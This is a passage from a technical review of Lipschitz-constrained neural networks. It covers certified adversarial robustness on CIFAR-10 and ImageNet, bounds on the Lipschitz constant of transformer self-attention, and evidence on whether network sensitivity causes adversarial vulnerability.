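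Rescaling alone does not improve the certificates. For two classes and a given boundary, the best possible 1-Lipschitz score is the signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, and its certificates are exact. The difficulty is finding a network that has both a good boundary and a score close to this distance.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is poorly suited to training with a small Lipschitz constant. At an image 0.5 from the boundary, a 1-Lipschitz score is at most 0.5, so the correct class has a probability of at most 62% and the loss is at least 0.47. Training therefore still favors larger margins for images that are already classified correctly, which may worsen the results on other images.

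Béthune and colleagues control this with a temperature τ that multiplies the score before the loss is computed. (Distillation divides the logits by the temperature, so a high τ corresponds to a low distillation temperature.) With τ = 20, a score of 0.5 becomes 10 and the loss is almost zero, so training concentrates on images that are misclassified or near the boundary. A high τ favours accuracy but requires more training data to generalise well.

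A low τ favours large margins. As τ approaches zero, training maximises the average margin, with misclassified images counted as having negative margins. Béthune and colleagues proved that the resulting classifier can have an error rate arbitrarily close to 50% for some pairs of classes, even though the classes do not overlap. In a toy problem where each class had one cluster with 90% of its points and another with 10%, training with a low τ ignored the small clusters.

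With a well-chosen value of the loss parameter τ, a 1-Lipschitz network with only 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The default of τ = 1 therefore explains part of these networks' reputation for poor accuracy.

Multiplying a 1-Lipschitz score by L is the same as allowing a Lipschitz constant of L. In LiST (July 2026), Chiron and colleagues use this to choose L automatically. After each pass through the data, they find the temperature T that best corrects the network's confidence on held-out images, then divide L by T. An overconfident network has T > 1, so its L falls. On CIFAR-10, starting values from 0.01 to 10 all led to an L of about 35. The resulting probabilities differed from the actual accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 after ordinary training.

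The table compares LiST with networks trained at fixed values of L, with results in percent. Training subtracts the offset from the correct logit to encourage larger margins.

| CIFAR-10 network | Unperturbed | AutoAttack, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | Certified, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1 | 47.5 | 55.9 |
| L = 4 | 78.2 | 51.8 | 62.1 |
| L = 16 | 85.5 | 46.1 | 47.2 |
| L = 32 | 86.7 | 41.9 | 30.8 |
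| L = 128 | 88.6 | 32.8 | 0.8 |
| LiST | 86.6 | 43.3 | 34.5 |
| LiST with an offset of 3 | 76.9 | 53.0 | 63.1 |
| Adversarial training | 87.0 | 61.9 | – |
| Ordinary training | 93.0 | 0.3 | – |

Too tight a constraint can reduce even robustness, since L = 1 is worse than L = 4 in every column. A constraint can also improve robustness when it is too loose to certify almost anything. At L = 128, hardly any image has a certificate at 36/255, yet a third of the images withstand AutoAttack with perturbations 3.5 times as large. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) also compares two simple CIFAR-10 networks that both classify about 45% of images correctly. Fooling the one with constrained weights took larger ℓ2 perturbations.

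But under the same attack, an adversarially trained network with about 87% accuracy on unperturbed images is 20 points more accurate than the network with L = 32. Loose certificates cannot explain this difference, because accuracy under attack does not depend on a certificate.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table shows recent ℓ2 results in percent. BRONet is the network that Lai and colleagues built from their orthogonal layers. The extra data consists of synthetic images from a generative model. (Networks designed for ℓ∞ budgets use different layers.)

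| Dataset and network | Parameters | Extra data | Unperturbed | 36/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet, BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 | 37.6 | 19.6 |
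| ImageNet, BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | – |

On CIFAR-10, the largest LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of images at a perturbation budget of 0.42. The adversarially trained network in Chiron and colleagues' comparison withstands AutoAttack on 61.9% at the slightly larger budget of 0.5. Certified accuracy is therefore getting close to accuracy under attack, but LipNeXt needed synthetic images and a far larger network. The comparison favors LipNeXt because adversarial training also improves with synthetic images.

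On ImageNet, LipNeXt has more than 20 times as many parameters as BRONet. Compared with the BRONet trained on extra data, its accuracy is 4.7 points higher on unperturbed images, but its certified accuracy at a perturbation budget of 36/255 is only half a point higher. The advantage is larger at a budget of 1, where a LipNeXt trained for that budget has 22.4% certified accuracy and 41.0% accuracy on unperturbed images, compared with 14.2% and 18.8% for an earlier network with 51 million parameters.

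These ImageNet results are harder to compare with adversarial training, because the robust accuracies given earlier for ImageNet are for ℓ∞ budgets.

### Why a gap remains

Lai and colleagues attribute the gap to limited capacity. They prove that the training loss for insufficient margins cannot fall far below the test error if the class of networks is too simple to fit random labels. Their upper bound on the ability to fit random labels is L times the average length of an image, divided by the margin the loss requires. An average CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 30, so with L = 1 and a required margin of 0.2, the bound is 150. The quantity it bounds can never exceed 1, so the theorem does not constrain networks of this kind on CIFAR-10.

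Experiments give better evidence that capacity matters on large datasets. When Hu and colleagues widened LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels on 400 ImageNet classes, certified accuracy at a budget of 1 rose steadily from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth beyond 64 layers did not help. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) also takes the view that fitting the training data is harder for these networks than generalising from it.

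On CIFAR-10, a lack of training data seems to limit certified accuracy. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt further without adding images, accuracy on unperturbed images rose but certified accuracy fell. Adding synthetic images to BRONet's training, without changing the network's size, raised its certified accuracy by 7.7 points at 36/255 and by 12 points at 108/255. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, likewise argue that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stress the amount of training data.

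According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points of certified accuracy. At that rate, the 4 million synthetic images used for BRONet should have added about 30 points. Either the rate falls as networks improve, or synthetic images help much less than real ones.

A network's performance under a Lipschitz limit also depends on optimisation and the choice of loss. In Kuang and colleagues' MNIST experiment, training losses differed by a factor of more than 50 between layer designs, although every network met the same target constant of 10. Lai and colleagues raised an earlier network's certified accuracy on ImageNet from 35.3% to 36.6% by giving less weight in the loss to images that already had large margins.

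In theory, a global constraint still allows certified radii much larger than the usual budget. About 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class, so the function that Huster and colleagues construct could certify radii of about 2.3 for them, or 16 times the usual budget, though probably not for new images. A global constraint also limits the slope where there are no images, whereas adversarial training acts only near the training images. This extra restriction may account for some of the 20-point difference under AutoAttack, but the networks in that comparison also had different training losses. To separate the two effects, one could adversarially train the same architecture with and without the global limit.

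## How do Lipschitz constants behave in transformers?

Transformers, the networks behind most language models and many image classifiers, rely on dot-product self-attention. This layer has no finite global Lipschitz constant by itself, because it gets steeper as its inputs get larger. Normalising the inputs makes the constant finite, but not small. A language model trained with a guaranteed bound of 10 predicted 21% of tokens correctly, compared with 39% for an ordinary model. A version that matched the ordinary model's accuracy had a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

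### How self-attention works

A transformer splits its input into n tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each token by a vector xᵢ, its embedding. Self-attention replaces each vector with a weighted average of all of them, multiplied by a learned matrix V:

outputᵢ = V · (Pᵢ₁x₁ + … + Pᵢₙxₙ).

The weights Pᵢ₁, …, Pᵢₙ are the softmax of the scores

sᵢⱼ = (Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ) / √k,

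where Q and K are also learned matrices and k is the number of entries in Qxᵢ. The vector Qxᵢ is the query of token i, Kxⱼ is the key of token j, and Vxⱼ is its value. A transformer runs several such "heads" in parallel and alternates attention with small fully connected networks. As in a residual network, each block adds its output to its input.

A linear layer multiplies its input by fixed weights, so it has the same slope everywhere. Attention computes its weights from the tokens and then multiplies the same tokens by those weights.

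### Why the slope has no limit

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this makes the slope unbounded. The simplest case has tokens that are single numbers, with Q, K and V all equal to 1. Take three tokens, 0, s and −s, and consider the output for the first. All its scores are 0, so each token gets a weight of 1/3 and the output is 0. If the first token moves to a small value t, the scores of the other two become ts and −ts. Weight shifts from −s to s at a rate proportional to s, and this weight multiplies tokens of size s, so the effect on the output grows with s². The exact slope is the variance of the tokens plus 1/3:

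(2s² + 1) / 3.

The slope is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. With s = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.3 changes the output from 0 to about 9.5.

Kim and colleagues proved that dot-product self-attention with nonzero weight matrices has no finite Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm. This remains true when biases are added to the queries and keys. When they searched for inputs with a large Jacobian norm in a trained attention layer, the norm kept rising.

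The softmax is not the cause, because its Lipschitz constant is only 1/2. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proved that this value is exact in every ℓp norm. If the softmax outputs are p₁, …, pₙ, row i of the Jacobian contains pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on the diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ for each j ≠ i. The absolute values in the row sum to 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is at most 1/2. This bounds the ℓ∞ norm and, because the matrix is symmetric, the ℓ1 norm. A standard inequality extends the bound to the norms in between. Many earlier papers had used a constant of 1, and one had used 1/4, which is too small. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) had already derived the upper bound of 1/2 for the ℓ2 norm, but without a valid proof that it is tight.

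Nair also perturbed the attention scores of trained transformers at random. The largest ratio of the change in the softmax's output to the change in the scores was 0.4999 in the language model GPT-2 and 0.4995 in the newer Qwen3. Some attention heads therefore operate where the softmax is steepest. But these ratios don't measure how much the scores change when the input does.

### What layer normalisation changes

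Luo and colleagues note that attention is still locally Lipschitz, so its constant is finite on any bounded set of inputs. Most transformers bound the inputs with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Before the scale and shift, a token with 768 entries has length at most √768, or about 27.7.

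Software implementations of layer normalisation, like those of batch normalisation, add a small constant ε to the variance σ². The Jacobian that Kim and colleagues derive implies that the ℓ2 slope of layer normalisation is at most 1/√(σ² + ε), leaving out the learned scale. This bound is about 1 for a token with σ = 1, but for a token whose entries are all equal it is again about 316 if ε is 0.00001. Unlike batch normalisation, layer normalisation still computes σ from the current input after training, so it can be this steep when the network is in use.

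Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, bound the ℓ2 constant of one attention head for n tokens of length at most R:

L ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n), where A = KᵀQ/√k.

The bound grows as √n and, for large R, as R². If V and A have norm 1 and there are 100 tokens, the bound is 39 for R = 1 and about 3,500 for R = 10.

The √n is easy to explain. If all n tokens put their whole weight on one token, moving that token by δ moves every output by δ, and the combined ℓ2 change is √n · δ. Castin and colleagues proved that some inputs do reach this rate at any realistic sequence length. (For extremely long sequences they give another bound, which does not depend on n but grows exponentially with R².)

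The growth with R² is much less typical, because it requires a near-tie between scores. In the earlier example with s = 10, the slope is 67 when the first token sits exactly between two distant tokens. If the first token moves from 0 to 1, nearly all its weight goes to the token at 10, and the slope falls to about 0.01. Castin and colleagues proved that when almost any fixed set of tokens is scaled up, the local constant eventually drops to roughly ‖V‖ · √n or less, however large R becomes.

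They also measured local constants on text from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles, in passages of 2 to 100 tokens. In attention layers of BERT, an older language model, the constant grew approximately as n^(1/4), which is a factor of 2.7 over this range, compared with 7 for √n. The constant did grow as √n on token vectors that the researchers constructed to be sensitive, with about the same length as real ones. In the trained GPT-2, it could grow even faster than √n on real text, apparently because longer passages also produced longer token vectors. These growth rates do not show how far the measured constants lie below the bound.

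A finite constant can still be useless for certification. For an image classifier with 197 tokens of 768 entries each, the attention bound is about 37,000 if V and A have norm 1. Layer normalisation can multiply this by 316, giving almost 12 million for a single head in a single layer. Over twelve layers the bound would be about 10⁸⁵. As in other deep networks, this product is a poor estimate of the true constant.

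### Attention with a finite constant

Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with a distance. In their L2 attention, the score is

sᵢⱼ = −‖Qxᵢ − Kxⱼ‖² / √k,

with the same matrix for Q and K. A token's distance to itself is then 0, which is the best possible score, and the weight of a distant token shrinks exponentially. In the three-token example, the slope is 1.4 for s = 1 and almost exactly 1 for s = 10 and s = 100. If Q and K differ, a token can again be halfway between two distant keys, and the constant is infinite.

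For L2 attention, Kim and colleagues derive bounds on the Lipschitz constant that hold for inputs of any size. In the ℓ∞ norm, the bound grows only logarithmically with the number of tokens, n. With one-dimensional tokens and weights of 1, it is 11.5 for 100 tokens and 18.7 for 1,000. In the ℓ2 norm, the bound grows as √n · log n.

"The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention" tested how making attention Lipschitz affects performance by training language models to predict text one character at a time. Replacing the dot product with a distance hardly changed the results, and using the same matrix for queries and keys made them slightly worse. Dividing each attention block by the upper bound on its Lipschitz constant noticeably worsened results at a given depth, but adding layers made up for most of the difference. With a fixed learning rate, ordinary attention failed to train beyond 10 layers,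 whereas both Lipschitz versions still trained at 18. Only the attention blocks were bounded, so the experiment does not show that the whole network has a small Lipschitz constant.

*LipsFormer* (2023) is a vision transformer that keeps Q and K separate. It rescales queries and keys to length 1 before multiplying them, so each attention score depends only on the angle between them and lies between −τ and τ for a chosen τ. The values must also be bounded, because they multiply any change in the attention weights. Rescaling has the same weakness as layer normalisation, because a tiny change can turn a very short vector in a completely different direction. The design therefore needs a smoothing constant ε, and its Lipschitz bound grows as 1/√ε.

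LipsFormer also weakens its residual connections. If M blocks each have a constant of at most κ, and the network adds only 1/M of each block's output, the whole network's constant is at most

(1 + κ/M)^M ≤ e^κ,

regardless of depth. With κ = 2, this is at most 7.4. But κ is unlikely to be small. For 128 tokens, τ = 12, ε = 10⁻⁶ and weight matrices of norm 1, one term of the attention bound is already 390 million. Nair's constant for the softmax would halve that term, which makes little difference at this scale.

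### Limiting the slope in the query

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, use the variance that makes ordinary attention steep to keep the slope small. They separate the token being updated, the query x, from its context, the tokens y₁, …, yₙ. Their attention layer computes

x − η · (P₁Ay₁ + … + PₙAyₙ),

where the weights are the softmax of the scores x · Ayⱼ. Its Jacobian with respect to x is I − ηC, where C is the covariance matrix of the vectors Ayⱼ under these weights. The eigenvalues of C lie between 0 and the largest value of ‖Ayⱼ‖². As in the convex potential layer, which Furuya and colleagues use for the fully connected blocks, a small enough step makes the layer 1-Lipschitz in x. Here η must be at most 2 divided by that largest value.

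For example, with a query at 0 and a context of s and −s, C equals s² and η can be at most 2/s², which keeps the slope 1 − ηs² between −1 and 1 for any s. Larger tokens require a smaller step, so choosing η requires knowing how large the inputs to each layer can be.

The constant of 1 applies only when the query changes and the context stays fixed. When the context changes, the constant is finite but depends on the depth and on the size of the inputs. In an image classifier, each patch serves as both query and context, so changing the image changes both, and the combined constant may exceed 1. Furuya and colleagues cite another 2026 design whose self-attention layer is itself 1-Lipschitz.

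Their main theorem shows that, on a bounded domain, such transformers can come arbitrarily close to any single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in the query and has a fixed finite constant in the context, however many tokens there are. However, these networks also have input and output layers with no limit on their norms. The theorem covers only networks whose overall function satisfies the Lipschitz conditions, so someone training one would still have to enforce those conditions. Like other approximation theorems, it also does not show that training will find a good network.

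### Training with capped weights

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, capped the norm of every weight matrix throughout training, whereas LipsFormer sets the norms only at the start. To measure a change to the input, Newhouse et al. took the root mean square (RMS) of the changes to each token's entries and used the largest value across tokens. They rescaled the spectral norm to match.

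They compared several ways to cap the weights. Spectral normalisation divides the whole matrix by a number, which shrinks small singular values along with the largest. Their "spectral soft cap" mostly shrinks the large ones. It replaces each singular value σ with σ − ασ³, then applies σ + ασ³ to the result. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 2 becomes 1.37, while 0.1 hardly changes.

The choice of optimiser matters because a cap has to counteract each weight update. Muon, a recent optimiser, produces updates whose spectral norm is at most the learning rate η. With ordinary weight decay of strength λ, a matrix of norm w therefore has a norm of at most w(1 − λη) + η after the next step, so the norm cannot grow past 1/λ. AdamW, the usual optimiser, gives no such guarantee. In about 1,600 fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 800 small transformers trained on Shakespeare's text, Muon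 achieved a lower loss at a lower Lipschitz bound than AdamW.

The transformers have no layer normalisation. They use weakened residual connections, and they divide the attention scores by k instead of √k. With this scaling, the bound for attention is

max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)),

where the three norms are the largest RMS sizes of any value, query and key. If all three are 1, the bound is 1, but if they are 10, it is 100.

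On Shakespeare's text, a small transformer with a bound below 2 predicted 60% of characters correctly. Its loss of 1.29 was better than the 1.47 of a public baseline, although that baseline may not have been carefully tuned. Small bounds cost much more on internet text, where the models had 145 million parameters:

| Model | Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy, % | Largest activation |
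|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4 | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2 | 14 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5 | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5 | 160 |
| LipsFormer design | – | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1 | 61 |

Matching the ordinary model therefore required a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much text. The capped models trained stably without layer normalisation, whereas the same architecture diverged without caps. The figure for LipsFormer may be too low, because Newhouse and colleagues' calculation uses the size of an attention head where it should use the number of tokens. They note that LipsFormer's published code sets ε to 0, which may rule out any finite bound.

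### What a bound of 10²⁶⁴ means

The bound is useless as a certificate because, even with a logit margin of 10, it would guarantee robustness only to changes smaller than about 10⁻²⁶³. It also doesn't show that the model is unusually sensitive, since the ordinary model has no bound and nobody has measured the slopes of either model in this comparison.

Most of the bound probably comes from worst-case activations that never occur. By a rough calculation with all weight norms at 16, each layer could enlarge the activations almost 50-fold, so they could reach about 10²⁰ after twelve layers. The attention bound multiplies two of these worst-case sizes in every layer. Yet the largest activation that Newhouse and colleagues observed, on a batch of 393,000 tokens, was 160. They conclude that the model operates far from the worst case.

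The small activations do not prove that the slopes are small, since a function can oscillate rapidly between −1 and 1. A better test would be to measure Jacobian norms on real text, or to search for small changes to the embeddings that alter the output. Newhouse and colleagues attacked only the two simple, fully connected CIFAR-10 classifiers described earlier, which were equally accurate. The one with a bound of 15.2 was more robust than the one with a bound of 7,619. This supports capping weights in small networks, but it is not evidence about transformers whose bound is 10²⁶⁴.

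### Vision transformers

Lipschitz bounds are easier to apply to images than to text. A vision transformer turns each patch of pixels into a vector with a linear layer, so multiplying a bound for changes to the embeddings by that layer's norm gives a bound for changes to the pixels. The number of tokens is also usually fixed. Castin and colleagues therefore consider dividing each attention layer in a vision transformer by its bound promising. They warn against doing this for text of varying length, because a bound that covered every length would severely restrict the model on short passages.

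The Swin transformers described earlier show that training can make a vision transformer much less sensitive near real images and able to withstand strong attacks. Proving that it is robust is harder. Furuya and colleagues list several attempts to certify vision transformers by controlling their Lipschitz constants, including one from 2025. But LipNeXt, which has the best certified accuracies given earlier for ℓ2 perturbations, does not use attention.

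For language models, all these constants describe changes to embeddings, whereas users supply discrete tokens.

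## Is high sensitivity the cause of adversarial vulnerability or a symptom?

Neither large layer norms nor a large global Lipschitz constant makes a network vulnerable. High local sensitivity relative to the logit margin accompanies every adversarial example, almost by definition. Researchers therefore disagree mainly about why training produces such steep functions. Some attribute the steepness to how networks are initialised, and others to the data, which may contain useful signals so faint that only a steep function can use them.

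### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who blames adversarial examples on high sensitivity may mean any of these:

- Large layer norms cause vulnerability.
- A large global Lipschitz constant causes vulnerability.
- High local sensitivity, relative to the logit margin, causes vulnerability.

The claims about layer norms and the global constant could turn out to be false. The claim about local sensitivity hardly could. Suppose an image has a logit margin of m and an adversarial example at a distance ε. The gap between the correct class and the new label starts at m or more and falls to zero or below on the way, so

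m / ε ≤ average slope of the gap along the way ≤ local Lipschitz constant of the gap.

If an image has a margin of 5 and changing each pixel by at most 1/255 flips its label, the average slope between the image and its adversarial example is at least 1,275. The steep slope follows from the margin and the size of the change, so finding it doesn't explain the vulnerability. To explain it, we need to know why training produces a margin that falls from 5 to 0 over such a short distance, when much flatter functions could label the training images equally well.

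A network can be steep at an image and still robust there, so the converse does not hold. The slope at a single point therefore differs from vulnerability, and researchers can test whether changing one changes the other.

### Large layer norms and large global constants

Liang and Huang (2021), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, describe the reasoning behind penalties on layer norms. Supposedly, large layer norms make the global Lipschitz constant large, a large global constant makes the local constants near the data large, and large local constants let small perturbations change the prediction. Liang and Huang found counterexamples to the first two steps.

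They first construct a ReLU network whose layers have arbitrarily large norms but whose Lipschitz constant is 0. One layer passes on only coordinates that the next layer multiplies by zero, much as in the earlier pair of units, where the second never switches on.

They also construct a robust network with an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant. They assume that images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, so the balls of radius ε around them do not overlap. Take a function that equals 1 on every ball of class 1, 2 on every ball of class 2, and so on. It is continuous on these balls, so a large enough network can approximate it to within 0.1, and rounding the output gives the correct label throughout every ball. Liang and Huang then add two blocks of inputs far from the images, with a tiny space between them. The same network must output about −1.1 on one block and 0.1 on the other.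 Its output changes by at least 1 across the space, so the Lipschitz constant grows without limit as the space closes, while the labels near the images stay correct. (The blocks lie outside the range of valid pixel values, but the trick works in any region without images.)

Their experiments used four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and four ways to limit layer norms: weight decay, clipping each layer's singular values, and penalties on each layer's ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm. Under AutoAttack with ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, every network had a robust accuracy near zero. The results at 1/255 were mixed. Liang and Huang tried each method at four strengths, which gives 16 regularised versions of each network (accuracies in percent):

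| Network | Unperturbed, plain | Robust, plain | Robust, regularised | Versions more robust than plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 90.4 | 60.2 | 48.8 to 62.5 | 6 of 16 |
| ResNet-18 | 93.2 | 37.0 | 20.0 to 43.2 | 9 of 16 |
| SENet-18 | 93.1 | 35.7 | 23.5 to 38.2 | 7 of 16 |
| RegNetX-200MF | 91.8 | 34.8 | 23.2 to 34.3 | 0 of 16 |

In all four networks, the strongest setting of every method gave lower robust accuracy than no regularisation. Liang and Huang suggest that a network with restricted weights may have to give up flatness near the data to keep its accuracy. However, in the 2020 preprint of the paper, they also clipped singular values at 0.1, far below the other settings, and this gave ResNet-18 its best robust accuracy, 44.1%.

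Adversarially trained versions of the four networks were far more robust than the ordinary versions, but the measured norms of their layers were similar or larger.

This is strong evidence against using layer norms as a measure of vulnerability, but weaker evidence about the global constant. With batch normalisation, we can infer little about the function from the norm of a convolution. The preprint also reports that the norms of the batch normalisation layers sometimes grew very large when a penalty shrank the other layers. Capping them at 5 did not help robustness, but eighteen layers with a norm of 5 can still contribute a factor of almost 4 trillion to the bound on the global constant, so none of these networks had a guaranteed small one. The comparison by Chiron and colleagues showed that limiting the constant of the whole network can work much better, even when the limit is loose.

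Liang and Huang also cite BCOP, a network with orthogonal convolutions that kept only 8.4% accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, while the best methods at the time reached about 59.5%. But BCOP limits the Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm, and this budget allows ℓ2 changes 12 times as large as the usual certified radius. The example shows that the guarantee doesn't carry over to another norm, not that the constraint fails. Liang and Huang also argue that enforcing a small global constant may hurt accuracy. For example, no 1-Lipschitz function can fit 1/x well between 0.5 and 1. This is a problem for regression but not for classification, because rescaling a classifier's logits doesn't change its labels.

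### The case for steepness as a cause

Networks are already highly sensitive to small input changes before training. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, studied convolutional networks with random weights and a single output whose sign is the label. They proved that, for an input x of dimension d, a change of ℓ2 length around ‖x‖/√d is typically enough to flip the sign. For a CIFAR-10 image this length is about 0.5, up to a constant factor that the theorem does not specify. One gradient step is enough to find such a change.

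The proof has three parts. With high probability, the output at x has size at most a, the gradient there has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Someone who follows the gradient for that distance therefore changes the output by at least

(2a/C) · (2C/3) = 4a/3,

which is more than a, so the sign flips. The theorem requires smooth activations, a fixed depth and limits on how the width changes between layers. Earlier proofs had covered fully connected ReLU networks.

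An untrained network has no accuracy to lose, so this result does not explain errors after training. But it means training starts from a steep function, and the ordinary loss does little to flatten it in directions that do not matter for the training images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues add that the usual initialisation cannot produce small gradients, and that starting with smaller weights would weaken the signal too much for deep networks to train. In trained networks, vulnerability grows with √d, which fits this account.

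The other main evidence comes from interventions. The gradient penalty of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, which uses only unperturbed images, raised ImageNet accuracy under a 4/255 attack from 0% to 51.6%. A slightly stronger penalty raised it to 52.5% but lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.5 points. This improvement does not follow by definition, because a function can be flat at an image and steep a short distance away. That is probably why the penalty failed in the ResNet-50 with ReLUs, which had a robust accuracy of 6.8%, compared with 30.0% with GELU. Such failures may help explain why, as Finlay and Oberman noted in 2019, earlier gradient penalties had not matched multi-step adversarial training.

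Simon-Gabriel and colleagues call large gradients the primary cause of adversarial examples, mainly because gradient norms predicted vulnerability so well in their experiments. But they tested tiny perturbations, for which a network is nearly linear, so much of this relationship follows from the dual-norm rule.

A second experiment by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggests that the direction of the gradient matters too. The pixels with the largest gradients tend to lie in flat parts of the image in ordinary networks, but along its edges in robust ones. They trained a network to align its class gradients with image edges, without penalising the gradients' size. It reached a robust accuracy of 35.0% and classified 76.8% of unperturbed images correctly. Robustness can improve only if the gap falls more slowly on the way to the decision boundary, relative to the logit margin. Here, the slope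 became flatter because the training changed which parts of the image the network uses.

### A smooth and accurate classifier exists

Perhaps accurate classifiers have to be steep because images of different classes lie close together. Yang and colleagues tested this by measuring the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels:

| Dataset | Between training images | From test to training images | Usual budget |
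|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. In every dataset, images of different classes are more than twice the perturbation budget apart, so the perturbation balls around them do not overlap.

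Yang and colleagues then proved that such data allows a classifier that is smooth, accurate and robust. Let r be half the smallest distance between classes. For each class i, define

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest point of class i) / r,

and choose the class with the lowest value. Moving x by some distance changes its distance to any set by at most that much, so each fᵢ has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. At a point of class y, f_y is 0 and every other value is at least 2. A perturbation shorter than r leaves f_y below 1 and all the others above 1, so the label stays correct. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual budget.

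They conclude that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict, and that current training methods cause the trade-off between them. They concede that the theorem covers all possible images of each class, while their measurements cover only the images in the datasets. This gap is large because computing fᵢ requires knowing every point of class i. With only the training images, the construction becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which recognises photographs poorly from raw pixels. The theorem would even apply to images with random labels, as long as no two images were too close together. It therefore shows that an accurate classifier need not be steep, but not that a learner could find one that isn't.

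### Existence does not imply learnability

Prach and Lampert's "no free robustness" theorem, in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, makes this objection precise. They proved that for any number of training examples n, there is a family of two-class problems with these properties:

1. Every problem in the family has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.
2. A simple algorithm always finds a classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy.
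3. Every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51%, averaged over the family.

Each input has d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 coordinates. All but the last are 1 or −1 at random, and the label is an arbitrary function φ of them. The last coordinate equals the label times a tiny number δ. A classifier that uses the sign of the last coordinate is always right on unperturbed inputs, but an attacker can set that coordinate to zero with a perturbation of length δ. A robust classifier must compute φ from the other coordinates.

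With 50,000 training examples, d is 23, so φ assigns a label to each of 2²² (about 4.2 million) combinations. The training set contains at most 1.2% of them. φ could assign any label to the rest, so a learner that cannot rely on the last coordinate can only guess.

Points with different labels are at least 2 apart in every coordinate where their signs differ, except the last, so Yang and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a smooth, robust classifier exists here too. But the only rule a learner can find is steep relative to its margin, because it has to change its answer within a distance of 2δ. In this example, the steepness results from the limits on what can be learned from the data.

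The example is extreme because φ has no pattern, whereas real classes do have patterns. Prach and Lampert themselves point out that people recognise images both accurately and robustly. A learner with suitable built-in assumptions might therefore need far less data than the theorem suggests.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 are closer to practice. After long training, 1-Lipschitz networks fitted the training images almost perfectly, and one network's certificates held even for perturbations of length 1, but the networks performed much worse on test images. Training can thus find a smooth function that fits the training images, as the separation theorem suggests, but finding one that also works for new images is harder.

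### Faint but useful features

One view is that networks are highly sensitive because they use non-robust features, a term from a 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues. These are patterns that predict the label on new images but that a small perturbation can erase or reverse. If a pattern has a typical size of 0.01 and the network must produce a logit gap of 4 from it, the slope must be about 400, so using the pattern requires high sensitivity.

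Prach and Lampert looked for such patterns by splitting CIFAR-10 images into principal components, perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then trained ordinary networks on some of the 3,072 components:

| Components kept | Share of variance | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 | 72% | 43% |
| All but the first 512 | 2% | 85% |
| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | 39% |

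Images vary too little in the last 1,024 components for robust classification. By a rough calculation, two images typically differ by an ℓ2 distance of only 0.27 in these components, whereas robustness to perturbations of 0.14 requires classes to be at least 0.28 apart. An ordinary network can still use these components to classify images much better than chance.

The components after the first 512 together have a typical length of nearly 2, so their small share of the variance does not by itself rule out robust classification. In a more convincing test, Prach and Lampert removed only components 17 to 512. Ordinary networks still reached 86% accuracy, but robust test accuracy was 35%. By comparison, one of their architectures reached 61.7% certified accuracy on the full images.

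Faint features cannot be the whole explanation, because networks with random weights are highly sensitive to their input without having seen any data. Enlarging images by copying pixels also adds no new features, yet it makes ordinarily trained networks more vulnerable.

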